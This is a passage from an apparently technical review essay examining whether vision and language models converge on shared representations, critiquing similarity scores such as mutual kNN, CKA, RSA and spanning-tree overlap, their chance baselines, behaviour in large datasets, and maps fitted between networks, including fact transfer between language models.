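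The test at σ = 0.1 may be too narrow to support that conclusion. In Huh and colleagues' protocol every vector has length 1, so two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9, which would usually count as close, have a squared distance of 0.2. At σ = 0.1 their RBF similarity is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, while an input's similarity to itself is 1. Unless neighbours are much closer than this, they barely affect the score, so it could not be used to detect agreement on their distances.

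At σ = 0.5, the same two inputs have a similarity of 0.67, while two inputs at right angles have a similarity of 0.02. This bandwidth gives much more weight to neighbours than to distant inputs, so it is probably a better test of local distances. Gröger and colleagues did find agreement at this bandwidth, but it does not rise steadily with capability as mutual kNN does.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

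Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which states that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. The name refers to Aristotle's view that universal forms lie in what particular things have in common, rather than in a separate realm as Plato held. The hypothesis likewise concerns only relations among the inputs, not a single underlying geometry that every network approximates.

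Gröger and colleagues say their Aristotelian hypothesis "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. If two networks matched in their whole geometry, each input would also have the same neighbours in both, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. The reverse does not hold, because the same neighbourhoods can be arranged in many ways. They also say their results don't rule out global convergence in larger or differently constructed settings.

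Perfect global agreement implies local agreement, but a high global score does not guarantee a high local one. Two networks can have a CKA of 0.99 because they share one dominant feature, yet differ in the finer features that determine which inputs are closest to each other. The global score can therefore rise without the local score rising, so the hypotheses of global and local convergence make partly separate predictions about networks that are still far from identical.

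On the project page, Gröger and colleagues also argue that the local claim is easier to test, because supporters of a shared global geometry can blame a negative result on the score. But supporters of the local claim could also dismiss a negative result, by changing the number of neighbours or the set of inputs. Either claim becomes testable once its supporters specify the score, the inputs and the expected result in advance.

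The word "converge" is also stronger than the evidence. The highest cross-modal mutual kNN that Huh and colleagues reported was 0.16, which would be about 0.15 after calibration. A rise to that level supports the claim that neighbour agreement grows with capability, but it is weak evidence on whether agreement will keep rising towards 1, particularly since comparing ten neighbours among only 1,024 inputs is a coarse test.

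### Neighbours or links across the whole dataset

In September 2026, You and colleagues challenged the contrast between local and global similarity. Mutual kNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. The loss of CKA's trend could therefore come from its use of numerical similarities rather than its global scale.

To separate these possibilities, You and colleagues used a score that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A program builds the tree by sorting all pairs of inputs by distance and, starting with the closest, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect the two inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees.

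After a shuffle, a link in one tree has a 2/n probability of appearing in the other, because each tree contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links. This chance baseline is 0.002 for 1,024 inputs and, like the mutual kNN baseline, does not depend on width. For the four pictures in the toy example, the two trees share two of their three links, so the score is 0.67 against a baseline of 0.50.

You et al. applied mutual kNN and tree overlap to 204 pairs of the same kinds of models, repeating the whole search over layers for each of 500 shuffles. Both scores were significant for every pair.

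Both scores also rose with model size. Within language model families, the average rank correlation between size and similarity was 0.91 for mutual kNN and 0.77 for tree overlap. Within vision model families, the averages were 0.76 and 0.89, respectively. You et al. conclude that convergence is not limited to local neighbourhoods.

They are right that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. But tree overlap is less global than it sounds, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, leaving ties aside. Two inputs share such a link when each is the other's nearest neighbour, so with 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links join an input to its nearest neighbour. Across the 204 pairs, mutual kNN and tree overlap have a rank correlation of 0.97, which is partly expected because the two scores count many of the same links.

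Suppose 1,024 photographs form 64 well-separated groups of 16. The tree has 960 links inside the groups and 63 between them. Two networks that agreed perfectly inside the groups but arranged the groups completely differently would still score at least 0.94. You et al. acknowledge that individual links can be short and that "global" refers to the connected tree as a whole. A stricter version of the score would count only links between inputs that are not among each other's ten nearest neighbours.

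RSA with ranked distances would also test their argument. It uses every pair of inputs, compares only the order of the distances, and has a chance level near zero at any width. Gröger and colleagues tested RSA on simulated data, but their table of trends for trained models does not include it.

### Stricter agreement on distances

You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. They kept the same shared neighbours and shared tree links but gave each a weight between 0 and 1:

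weight = exp(−|log(distance in X / distance in Y)| / t).

Before this step, they divided each network's distances by their 90th percentile so that overall scale did not matter. A smaller tolerance t makes the comparison stricter. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and 0.00007 at t = 0.01.

The table shows the average calibrated score as a share of its value without weights, and the number of pairs that remained significant.

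| Tolerance t | Mutual kNN kept | Tree overlap kept | Significant pairs, mutual kNN | Significant pairs, tree overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 183 | 82 |

A moderate mismatch in distances is enough to produce this steep decline. Suppose the absolute log ratios of the distances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, a difference of about 18%. The average weight is then 1 / (1 + 0.17/t), or 85% at t = 1, 37% at 0.1 and 5.6% at 0.01. These values are close to those measured for mutual kNN, so the measurements are consistent with vision and language models placing their shared neighbours at distances that differ by roughly a fifth on average.

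These experiments don't provide the baseline needed to judge whether that is good agreement. Distances to near neighbours may fall within a narrow range in any network, and if so, two unrelated sets of distances would also differ by only about a fifth. Shuffling the captions doesn't test this, because it removes most of the shared neighbours, so the shuffled score is low whether or not the distances agree. A more suitable null would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only their distances.

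You and colleagues expected the scores to fall as the tolerance tightened, so they also checked whether the trend with model size persisted. The next table gives the average rank correlations between size and calibrated similarity within families.

| What grows | Score | No weights | t = 1 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Mutual kNN | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
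| Language model | Tree overlap | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | Mutual kNN | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Tree overlap | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.17 |

To test the weakening between t = 1 and t = 0.0001, they reassigned the size labels within each family in every possible way, which gave 17,280 reassignments for language models and 124,416 for vision models. Each model kept its new label in every pair that included it, so the test accounted for the same models recurring in many pairs. All four declines were significant. The same kind of test would suit the correlation of 0.45 that Gröger and colleagues found for linear CKA.

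Rank correlations don't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor, but they fall when the scores become noisier. A pair of models with a mutual kNN of 0.15 has about 1,500 shared neighbours in total across the 1,024 inputs. At t = 0.0001, those neighbours together weigh about as much as one fully counted neighbour. The score then depends on a few near-coincidences, so a weak trend is unsurprising.

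The results at t = 0.1 are more informative, since the weights still add up to about 600 neighbours. Requiring distances to agree this closely considerably weakens the trend with language model size, but barely changes the trend with vision model size for mutual kNN.

You and colleagues found almost the same pattern when they divided by the 50th, 75th or 95th percentile instead of the 90th. Cosine similarity gave a similar decline, but this is not an independent check because the cosine determines the distance between vectors of length 1. Agreement fell slightly faster with a distance that adapts to the spread of the data around each input. On 143 pairs of vision and language models tested with videos, mutual kNN kept 81% of its value at t = 1 and 29% at t = 0.1.

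The two papers agree that the trend in neighbour overlap remains after calibration but weakens when numerical distances have to match. They disagree about whether the neighbour result is specifically local. You et al. have shown that it extends to the links of a spanning tree, but so many of those links join nearest neighbours that this does not yet show that networks increasingly agree on how distant groups of inputs are arranged.

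### Baselines in other recent claims

Other studies of convergence from 2025 and 2026 vary in how much they do to rule out chance and simpler explanations. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Depending on the model, the input is the three-dimensional positions of atoms, a molecule written as a string of characters, a protein sequence or ordinary language.

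They report substantial agreement between models that take different kinds of input. They also find that models of materials become more similar to the best-performing model as they predict energy more accurately, and conclude that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

Edamadaka and colleagues compare only the last hidden layer of each model, so no search over layers inflates the scores. They report their main results as raw values of CKNNA and of distance correlation, a global score. CKNNA changes little with width, but its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs. They observe that the scores between string-based and atom-based models exceed the highest scores between vision and language models, but this comparison requires both studies to use the same numbers of neighbours and inputs.

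The chance level of distance correlation can depend on the networks being compared. The squared distance correlation, as usually defined, compares two centred tables of distances in the same way that CKA compares tables of inner products. The exact formula for the average over all shuffles therefore applies to the squared distance correlation too, and this baseline rises with the effective dimension calculated from the distance tables. A trend in raw distance correlation could come partly from differences in effective dimension, and shuffling the structures for each pair of models would show how much.

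Shared training data could also explain the trend. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a tree by similarity, models trained on the same dataset tended to group together, and training data appeared to matter more than architecture. Models that predict energy well may resemble the best model partly because they learned from the same materials. The trend also appears within families of models, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a stronger control would compare models with the same training data and different accuracy.

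Edamadaka and colleagues also found that on molecules unlike the materials in their training data, the models had larger energy errors and lower local agreement, but higher global agreement. The researchers interpret this as a collapse onto representations that carry little information. Models can therefore score higher on global similarity because they fail to distinguish the inputs, so a high score alone is not evidence that they have learned the structure of the world.

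Mahner and colleagues study 162 vision models and report a much fuller set of baselines, including shuffled images, noise, pixels, untrained networks and a ceiling from repeated runs of the analysis. Like Edamadaka and colleagues, they use a single layer from each model. They also check how much their results depend on the choice of images and models. Their ranking of models by universality correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from a different image collection, which shows objects in cluttered scenes, and at 0.97 with the ranking from random samples of 32 models.

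Mahner and colleagues found that neither model size nor performance explained universality, but Huh and colleagues found that vision models that solve more tasks are more alike. Both results can be correct, because Huh and colleagues compared models of similar competence, while Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's agreement with all the others. If strong models resemble each other but not weak models, comparing models of similar competence will show a trend, and averaging over all models may not. The studies also used different images, similarity scores and measures of performance, so running both analyses on the same models would be the most direct way to find out why the results differ.

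## Agreement in larger and denser datasets

The neighbour agreement that remains after calibration comes from samples of about 1,024 images and captions. Koepke and colleagues measured the same agreement among as many as 15 million items. With ten neighbours per item, almost all of the agreement disappeared.

### Neighbours in a sparse sample

Suppose a sample of 1,024 pictures contains only one lighthouse. Its nearest neighbours might be a church tower and a harbour, because the sample has no other lighthouses. The harbour can be a neighbour in both a vision model and a language model without the models agreeing on anything specific to lighthouses. In a collection of millions that includes hundreds of lighthouses, all ten nearest neighbours could be lighthouses. The nearest ones may then be those of the same shape in the vision model and those in the same country in the language model.

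Nearest neighbours get much closer as a collection grows. In Koepke and colleagues' data, the cosine similarity between a Wikipedia caption and its nearest neighbour in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B rises from about 0.50 among 1,024 captions to 0.76 among a million. For images in the vision model DINOv2, the similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.91.

Mutual kNN therefore tests finer or coarser distinctions depending on k/n, the share of the data that counts as near. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about the nearest 1%. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so the nearest 1% would be as many pictures as ten whole classes contain. A group of that size is narrower than all animals or all vehicles, but broader than a single breed of dog.

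If k grows in proportion to n, each neighbourhood covers the same region of the space but contains more points. The score for any two networks should then settle at a fixed value, however similar or different the networks are. Koepke and colleagues found that the score stays stable when k = n/100, which means 150,000 neighbours among 15 million items. This stability is expected from sampling, so it is not evidence that the networks agree at finer scales.

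### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia image-caption pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in increasingly large collections. One had a million pairs from Wikipedia and another had 15 million from LAION, a set of captioned web images. They first removed near-duplicate images and exact duplicate captions. The next table gives the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, with the chance level k/(n − 1) calculated for each.

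| Items | k | Share counted as near | Mutual kNN | Chance | Score / chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1% | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.00007% | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 12,000 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.000007% | 0.001 | 0.00000007 | 15,000 |

A lower chance level does not explain the fall in the score. With k = 10, the score drops by 0.127, while the chance level can drop by at most 0.0098, about 8% as much. Subtracting chance from both scores leaves 0.125 and 0.008, so the fall is 16-fold rather than 17-fold.

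The ratio to chance, in the last column, rises from 14 to 12,000 even though the score falls. This happens because the chance level falls much faster than the score, by a factor of about 15,000. A ratio to chance is useful for deciding whether two networks are related, but not for comparing how similar networks are across collections of different sizes.

The scores at 15 million items are also based on very few matches. With 1,024 queries, a score of 0.008 means about 80 shared neighbours out of more than 10,000, and a score of 0.001 with k = 1 means that about one query had a match. Koepke and colleagues inspected examples and report that most matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently. Agreement at 12,000 times chance could therefore be largely due to near-duplicates.

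If the dataset had no duplicates, those 80 matches would be evidence that the models agree on finer distinctions than broad categories. Suppose two models agreed perfectly on 100 equal groups but arranged the items inside each group in unrelated ways. Each group would hold 150,000 of the 15 million items, and the two models' lists of ten neighbours for an item would overlap by 10/150,000, or 0.00007, on average. The measured 0.008 is more than 100 times higher. Removing the remaining copies would show how much of the excess they account for.

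### Pairs of models from the same modality

Scores might fall sharply in any dense collection, even between networks that have much in common. To test this, Koepke and colleagues compared models that receive the same kind of input. With k = 1, the overlap between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the collection grew, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The score between vision and language models fell about 50-fold. DINOv2 and CLIP, which are trained with different methods, agreed less than the two DINOv2 models did, but their score was still much more stable than the one between vision and language.

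If the ceiling is 0.35 to 0.62, agreement between the vision and language models was 9% to 16% of the way from chance to the ceiling among 1,024 items with k = 1, and about 0.2% to 0.3% of the way among 15 million items.

Koepke and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations for the decline. They had chosen the pair of layers on the small sample, but the decline was the same when they chose it again at each size. It was also the same when they replaced DINOv2 or OpenLLaMA with other models. They then had a Gemini model write new descriptions, averaging 478 words, of a million Wikipedia images. The scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew. The pattern was the same when they compared a language model with a video model and an audio model on 100,000 clips each.

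However, same-modality pairs set a high benchmark for vision-language pairs, because two vision models receive identical pixels and two language models identical words, whereas a caption leaves out much of its picture. A fairer control would give two language models different, independently written descriptions of each picture. If their overlap also fell sharply, missing information could explain the fall in overlap between vision and language models. If it stayed high, the more likely explanation would be that vision and language models arrange the same information differently. The 478-word descriptions are a partial test of this, since they omit much less than ordinary captions do.

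### Newer language models

The trend with capability also depends on the number of neighbours compared, k. Among a million Wikipedia items, Koepke and colleagues no longer found higher agreement for stronger language models with k = 10, but the trend returned with k = n/100. They conclude that the trend reported by Huh and colleagues concerns coarse similarity. However, low scores make a trend harder to see. A score of 0.01 rests on about 100 shared neighbours, so sampling error would be around 10% of the score, and a modest difference between language models could go unnoticed. More queries would reduce this error.

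In a separate test on the original 1,024 pairs, Koepke and colleagues asked whether the trend extends to newer models. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark performance to mutual kNN for 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used. They then checked how well the line predicted the scores of 36 more recent models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the newer models' mean).

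R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the newer models' average. A negative value means the line predicts worse than that average. The table gives averages over four sizes of DINOv2, with RSA and CKA calibrated against shuffled pairs.

| Benchmark | Older models, mutual kNN | Newer models, mutual kNN | Newer models, RSA | Newer models, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
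| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

Only the two benchmarks closest to ordinary text prediction still show the trend, and only for mutual kNN. Even there the trend is fragile, because R² was negative in both groups on all six benchmarks when Koepke and colleagues separated models with only basic pretraining from those trained further to follow instructions or reason. Part of that drop may occur because a more uniform group is easier to describe by its own average.

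R² can be negative even when the trend continues. Suppose the old line predicts scores of 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20 for three new models, and the true scores are 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. Agreement still rises steadily with capability, though more slowly than before, but R² is −24. The evidence for a plateau comes from the plotted scores. Models stronger than the best of the original 19 show no higher agreement with DINOv2, and smooth curves fitted to RSA and CKA flatten over the range of the newer models.

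The plateau may partly reflect the captions. Across 21 language models, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between MMLU performance and agreement with a vision model when they used detailed captions written by people. The correlation was only 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions and 0.26 with short machine-written ones. With the detailed captions, agreement also correlated with ARC performance (0.73), but not significantly with GSM8K performance. They suggest that agreement with vision models is related more to knowledge of the world than to skill at arithmetic.

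These results are weaker evidence against the plateau than they seem. The 21 models include old and weak ones such as BLOOMZ, and the correlation across all of them can be high even if the strongest have levelled off. With so few models, the 95% intervals are also wide, roughly 0.03 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.32 to 0.85 for the detailed ones. Fitting a line to the older models on detailed captions and using it to predict the newer ones would test the two explanations against each other.

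The vision model may also limit the agreement, as the smaller video models seemed to do. Koepke and colleagues found the plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they did not test vision and language models that improve together.

### Several captions for one picture

Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument requires images and texts to be paired one-to-one, which is rare in real data. In the Wikipedia collection, about a quarter of the images have more than one caption, and 7% of the captions belong to more than one image.

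Koepke and colleagues tested how the mutual kNN score (k = 10) changes when the pairing is no longer one-to-one. They used one dataset with up to 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with up to 11 generated captions for each photograph. The score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

This fall is weak evidence about the networks, because the score would drop even for models that agreed perfectly about the prompts. With 12 images per prompt, each image has 11 others made from the same text, and these can fill its list of ten neighbours. When they do, the image's list has nothing in common with the language model's, because the language model has only one vector for that prompt and its ten neighbours must be other prompts. CKA and RSA hardly changed on the same data. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added,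 and between 0.47 and 0.50 as captions were added. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the result as a limitation of mutual kNN.

The same problem could account for some of the collapse among 15 million items. Web collections contain many photographs of popular subjects, and these may lie close together in a vision model while their captions are far apart in a language model. Koepke and colleagues also used a version of the score that counts everything within a fixed distance of each query. This score remained stable as the collection grew, but each neighbourhood also took in more items, so it tests only coarse agreement. A test of fine agreement that does not depend on crowding would have to compare the order of distances within a narrow group of items.

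### Broad and fine distinctions on ImageNet

ImageNet's class labels make such a comparison possible. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe each validation image at several lengths, from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. They then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models that were given the descriptions, and used the agreement between two vision models given the same images as the ceiling. Within-class RSA is calculated by correlating two models' distances separately within each class, then averaging the correlations over the classes.

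| Score | Vision-language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| Within-class RSA | 77–85% |
| Global RSA | 51–58% |

CKA comes closest to its ceiling because a few dominant directions determine most of it. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the three largest principal components held only about 30% of each model's variance but supplied 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between the two models was highest, at 0.75, when Koepke and colleagues kept only those three components, and it fell to 0.55 when they kept all components. For pairs of models within one modality, it fell by 0.02 or less. The smaller components therefore hold structure that models share within a modality but not across modalities.

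Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities agree on the coarse layout but organise the fine detail differently. Their figures support the first claim better than the second, because the modalities agreed about as well within classes as between them, relative to the agreement among vision models. When they compared only the average of the images in each class, they found a cross-modal RSA of 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 reached by the least similar pair of vision models. Within classes, the corresponding share was 77% to 85%.

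The low score comes from global RSA, which hardly measures distinctions within classes. In a sample with 15 images from each of 1,000 classes, only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same class, so global RSA mostly reflects how individual images relate to images of other classes, such as whether a particular photograph of a dog on a beach is closer to a boat or to a sofa. Averaging over each class removes these individual differences, which would explain why the class averages agree so much better.

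Herbst and colleagues reduced the representations of Wikipedia images and captions to their largest principal components before computing mutual kNN. Keeping about 100 components preserved most of the overlap between vision and language models, but keeping far fewer destroyed it. This is further evidence that agreement on the nearest 1% of items depends on considerably more than the three directions that dominate CKA.

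On ImageNet, longer descriptions raised agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, after which it levelled off well below the vision ceiling. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as Gemini's descriptions grew longer. The original captions were so poor that they reduced agreement even between language models. Two from different families scored 0.75 on those captions, while language models reading Gemini's text scored 0.92 or more. Gröger and colleagues' calibrated scores come from the original captions, so they probably understate how similar the models could be on better data.

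### Whether coarse agreement is partial convergence

Gröger and colleagues call the agreement that survives their calibration local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, because 10 or 100 neighbours among 1,024 items are about the nearest 1% or 10% of the data. The Aristotelian hypothesis does not specify how near a neighbour has to be. Koepke and colleagues' results do not refute it if neighbours are the nearest 1% of the data, but they are strong evidence against it if neighbours are the closest few items among millions.

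The spanning trees that You and colleagues compare don't settle the question, because they also come from small samples. In a tree of 1,024 items, a link can join two pictures only because the sample contains nothing more similar between them.

When k is fixed, adding items to a collection makes the test stricter without changing either network or the vectors they give the original queries. A fall in overlap is therefore not evidence that the networks are diverging. But same-modality pairs still agree under the stricter test, so the comparison with them is good evidence that vision and language models are far from having the same representation, and that a score from 1,024 items can't show how far.

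Even an overlap thousands of times its chance level shows only that representations are related, so the case for partial convergence depends on whether agreement grows as models become more capable. At the 1% scale, agreement grows across the older language models, but whether it keeps growing among newer ones depends on the benchmark and perhaps on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found no growth at the finest scales. The case for partial convergence is therefore reasonable for coarse structure but weak for finer structure.

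Part of the dispute is over what deserves explaining. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, senior author of the Platonic hypothesis paper, said that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". He finds cases of convergence more compelling than cases without it. Alexei Efros, who later co-wrote Koepke and colleagues' paper, thinks the differences are more revealing. He compared the gap between images and text to the gap between visiting an art museum and reading its catalogue.

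*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), which Isola co-supervised, accepts part of the criticism. It describes the extent of convergence as unclear and the agreement between modalities as mostly coarse. But it also shows that coarse agreement can be enough to match images with text without paired examples. The method clusters the images and the captions, finds the matching of clusters that gives the highest CKA, and refines it into a rotation from one space to the other.

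Across 21 pairs of vision and language models, an average of 15.4% of candidates were closer to an item than its true match was. Random matching would give 50%, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, reaches 0.06%. Shuffled rows could not produce this result, because the method does not use information about which rows belong together. The shared structure must therefore be strong enough to find without that information, but it is usually only precise enough to identify the right region of the other space rather than the exact item.

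## Maps fitted from one network to another

Schnaus and colleagues' matching method ends with a rotation that maps vectors from one network's space (the donor) into another's (the recipient). Most studies instead fit such a map on known pairs, then test whether it can predict the recipient's activations, find the right caption for an image, or replace part of the recipient while it runs. These tests can detect things that a similarity score misses, but fitting the map adds another source of chance agreement.

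### Regression, rotation and stitching

Linear regression maps one network's centred activations X to another's, Y, using the matrix W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖². The usual score, R², is the share of Y's variance that XW reproduces. W can stretch some directions of X, shrink others and discard the rest. A rotation, found by the Procrustes method, preserves all distances, so it can fit well only if the two representations have nearly the same geometry. Researchers often also fit one overall scale factor, and they count reflections as rotations.

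For the four pictures in the toy example, halving the kind column of X and doubling its size column gives Y exactly, so regression has an R² of 1, but no rotation improves the fit. Regression therefore tests whether X contains Y's information in linear form, while a rotation also tests whether that information is equally prominent in both networks.

Stitching places the map inside a working network. Researchers freeze both networks, run an input through the first layers of one, apply a small trainable map (the stitch), and pass the result to the remaining layers of the other. The score is the accuracy of the combined network. According to Koepke and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that early convolutional layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

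### Good fits between unrelated networks

Suppose X has 768 features, Y is unrelated to X, and there are 1,024 inputs. As with CCA, the columns of X span 768 of the 1,023 available dimensions. Regression reproduces the part of Y that lies in that span, which averages

in-sample R² = d / (n − 1) = 768 / 1,023 = 0.75.

Once X has 1,023 independent features, R² is 1 for any Y, including random numbers.

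A rotation has about half as many free parameters as a general linear map and can't stretch the data, so it overfits less. The table gives approximate scores for maps between unrelated Gaussian representations with 768 features each, fitted on 1,024 inputs and scored on the same inputs or on new ones.

| Map | R², same inputs | R², new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.75 | −3.0 |
| Rotation and best scale | 0.45 | −0.45 |

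Regression does badly on new inputs because it turns hundreds of accidental correlations into large weights. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which brings the score closer to zero.

Held-out data removes this inflation only if each group of related inputs stays on one side of the split. A stricter test uses data from another source. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun fitted maps from image networks to a text network on 30,000 captioned photographs from Flickr, then used a decoder trained only on text to turn the mapped vectors into captions. They scored the captions by their similarity to human ones (CIDEr) on Flickr and on a different collection, COCO.

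| Map | Flickr | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Two-layer network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The unrestricted linear map was slightly better on new Flickr photographs but much worse on COCO. It had apparently learned something specific to Flickr, which would have counted as agreement if the map had been tested only on Flickr.

Even with new inputs, a useless map can score above zero. Fitting the map again on shuffled pairs, with the same choice of layers, shows how well it can score without any true correspondence. A random rotation gives a similar baseline. In an earlier version of the captioning experiment, a random rotation scored 0.043 on CIDEr and the fitted rotation scored 0.431. But on BLEU-4, which counts matching word sequences, the random rotation scored 0.059, slightly more than the 0.054 that Balestriero and LeCun got by fitting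 a rotation on 1,014 pairs and retrieving the nearest human caption. Fluent, generic captions score above zero on BLEU-4 whatever the picture shows.

Researchers can also keep the map and shuffle the donor's activations at test time. *LatentPort* (2026) describes passing the memory state of a language model with 4 billion parameters to one with 9 billion, so that the larger model can continue a document without reading its beginning. In one experiment, the right document's state improved the prediction of each token by 0.948 nats over another document's state, which makes the correct token about 2.6 times as probable on average. In a second experiment, the wrong document's state gave a higher loss than no state (3.178 compared with 2.842). Comparing only against the shuffled state would therefore have overstated the benefit of the transfer.

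The stitch may also learn to solve the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this unwanted learning by stitching from a randomly initialised donor network. If an untrained donor reaches 60% accuracy and a trained one 70%, most of the accuracy comes from the stitch, the recipient's layers and whatever the random features preserve of the input.

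### Stitched networks with different representations

How researchers train the stitch affects what they can conclude from it. They can train it to give the correct labels, to reproduce the recipient's usual outputs, or to match the recipient's activations at the point where the networks join. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training on labels or outputs can be too forgiving, because the stitch can exploit irregularities in how the recipient makes decisions. Matching activations directly can be too strict, because it penalises differences that the recipient's later layers ignore. The paper proposes matching the activations of the later layers as well, up to the one before the output.

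A linear stitch can work even when two networks arrange their classes differently. Suppose both networks sort pictures into ten classes, and the donor's activations form ten tight clusters. If the centres of the clusters are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including the points where the recipient represents those classes. The combined network would then classify new pictures correctly, even if cats are near lorries in the donor and near dogs in the recipient. Testing the stitch on held-out data therefore wouldn't reveal this difference.

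Koepke and colleagues cite *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) as evidence that networks can agree in function even when their internal representations are misaligned. Successful stitching is therefore weak evidence that networks approach the same representation, and better evidence that the donor's layer contains the information the task needs in a form that a simple map can extract. A rotation fitted without reference to the task has much less room to compensate for misalignment.

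### Facts carried between language models

In November 2026, researchers at Stanford reported a transfer experiment that uses such a rotation. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, gave a recipient model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is". They replaced its activations at the word "Germany" with the donor model's activations at "France", after rotating and rescaling them, and checked whether the answer changed from Berlin to Paris. The map is

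mapped vector = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A),

where z_A is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average vectors, R is the rotation, and s is the ratio of their overall spreads.

The experiment covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. It used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models knew. They divided the facts by subject, so that no subject used to fit the rotation appeared in the test, and chose the layers on a separate validation set.

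The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of swaps (34% to 46% across pairs). When Cheng and colleagues inserted the recipient's own vector for "France" instead, the median was 55%, which serves as a ceiling. The rotated vector reached 60% to 93% of the ceiling, depending on the pair. The chance controls include random and shuffled rotations, and the best control for any pair reached 2.2%. Overfitting and the search over layers cannot explain a gap that large on unseen subjects.

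The rotations work almost as well across model families as within them. The published scores average about 42% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the eleven pairs across families. Chaining two rotations, to go from one model to another through a third, kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy.

More flexible maps rarely did better. The table counts the pairs in which each alternative differed significantly from the rotation.

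| Map | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Small trained network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Ridge regression did about as well as the rotation once its outputs had the right overall size. Regression shrinks its predictions towards the average when the fit is imperfect, and this shrinkage, rather than overfitting from extra flexibility, probably accounts for most of its disadvantage. The results show that a rotation is enough for this task, but not that the models' representations differ only by a rotation.

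The experiment also doesn't test whether transfer improves with capability. Seven donors from different families, too few to establish a trend, supplied vectors to the same recipient, Llama-3.1-8B. The largest donor, Gemma-2-27B, had the lowest accuracy at 35%, while Llama-3.2-3B reached 45%, so these scores give no sign that larger donors transfer better.

Cheng and colleagues also report that rotated vectors recovered 18% of what they call dark memories, facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall. They suggest that recall can fail because the model represents the subject poorly, even when it stores the fact. Alternatively, the donor's vector may already carry part of the answer. Testing facts that appeared only in the donor's training data would help distinguish the two explanations.

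### What transfer and similarity each leave out

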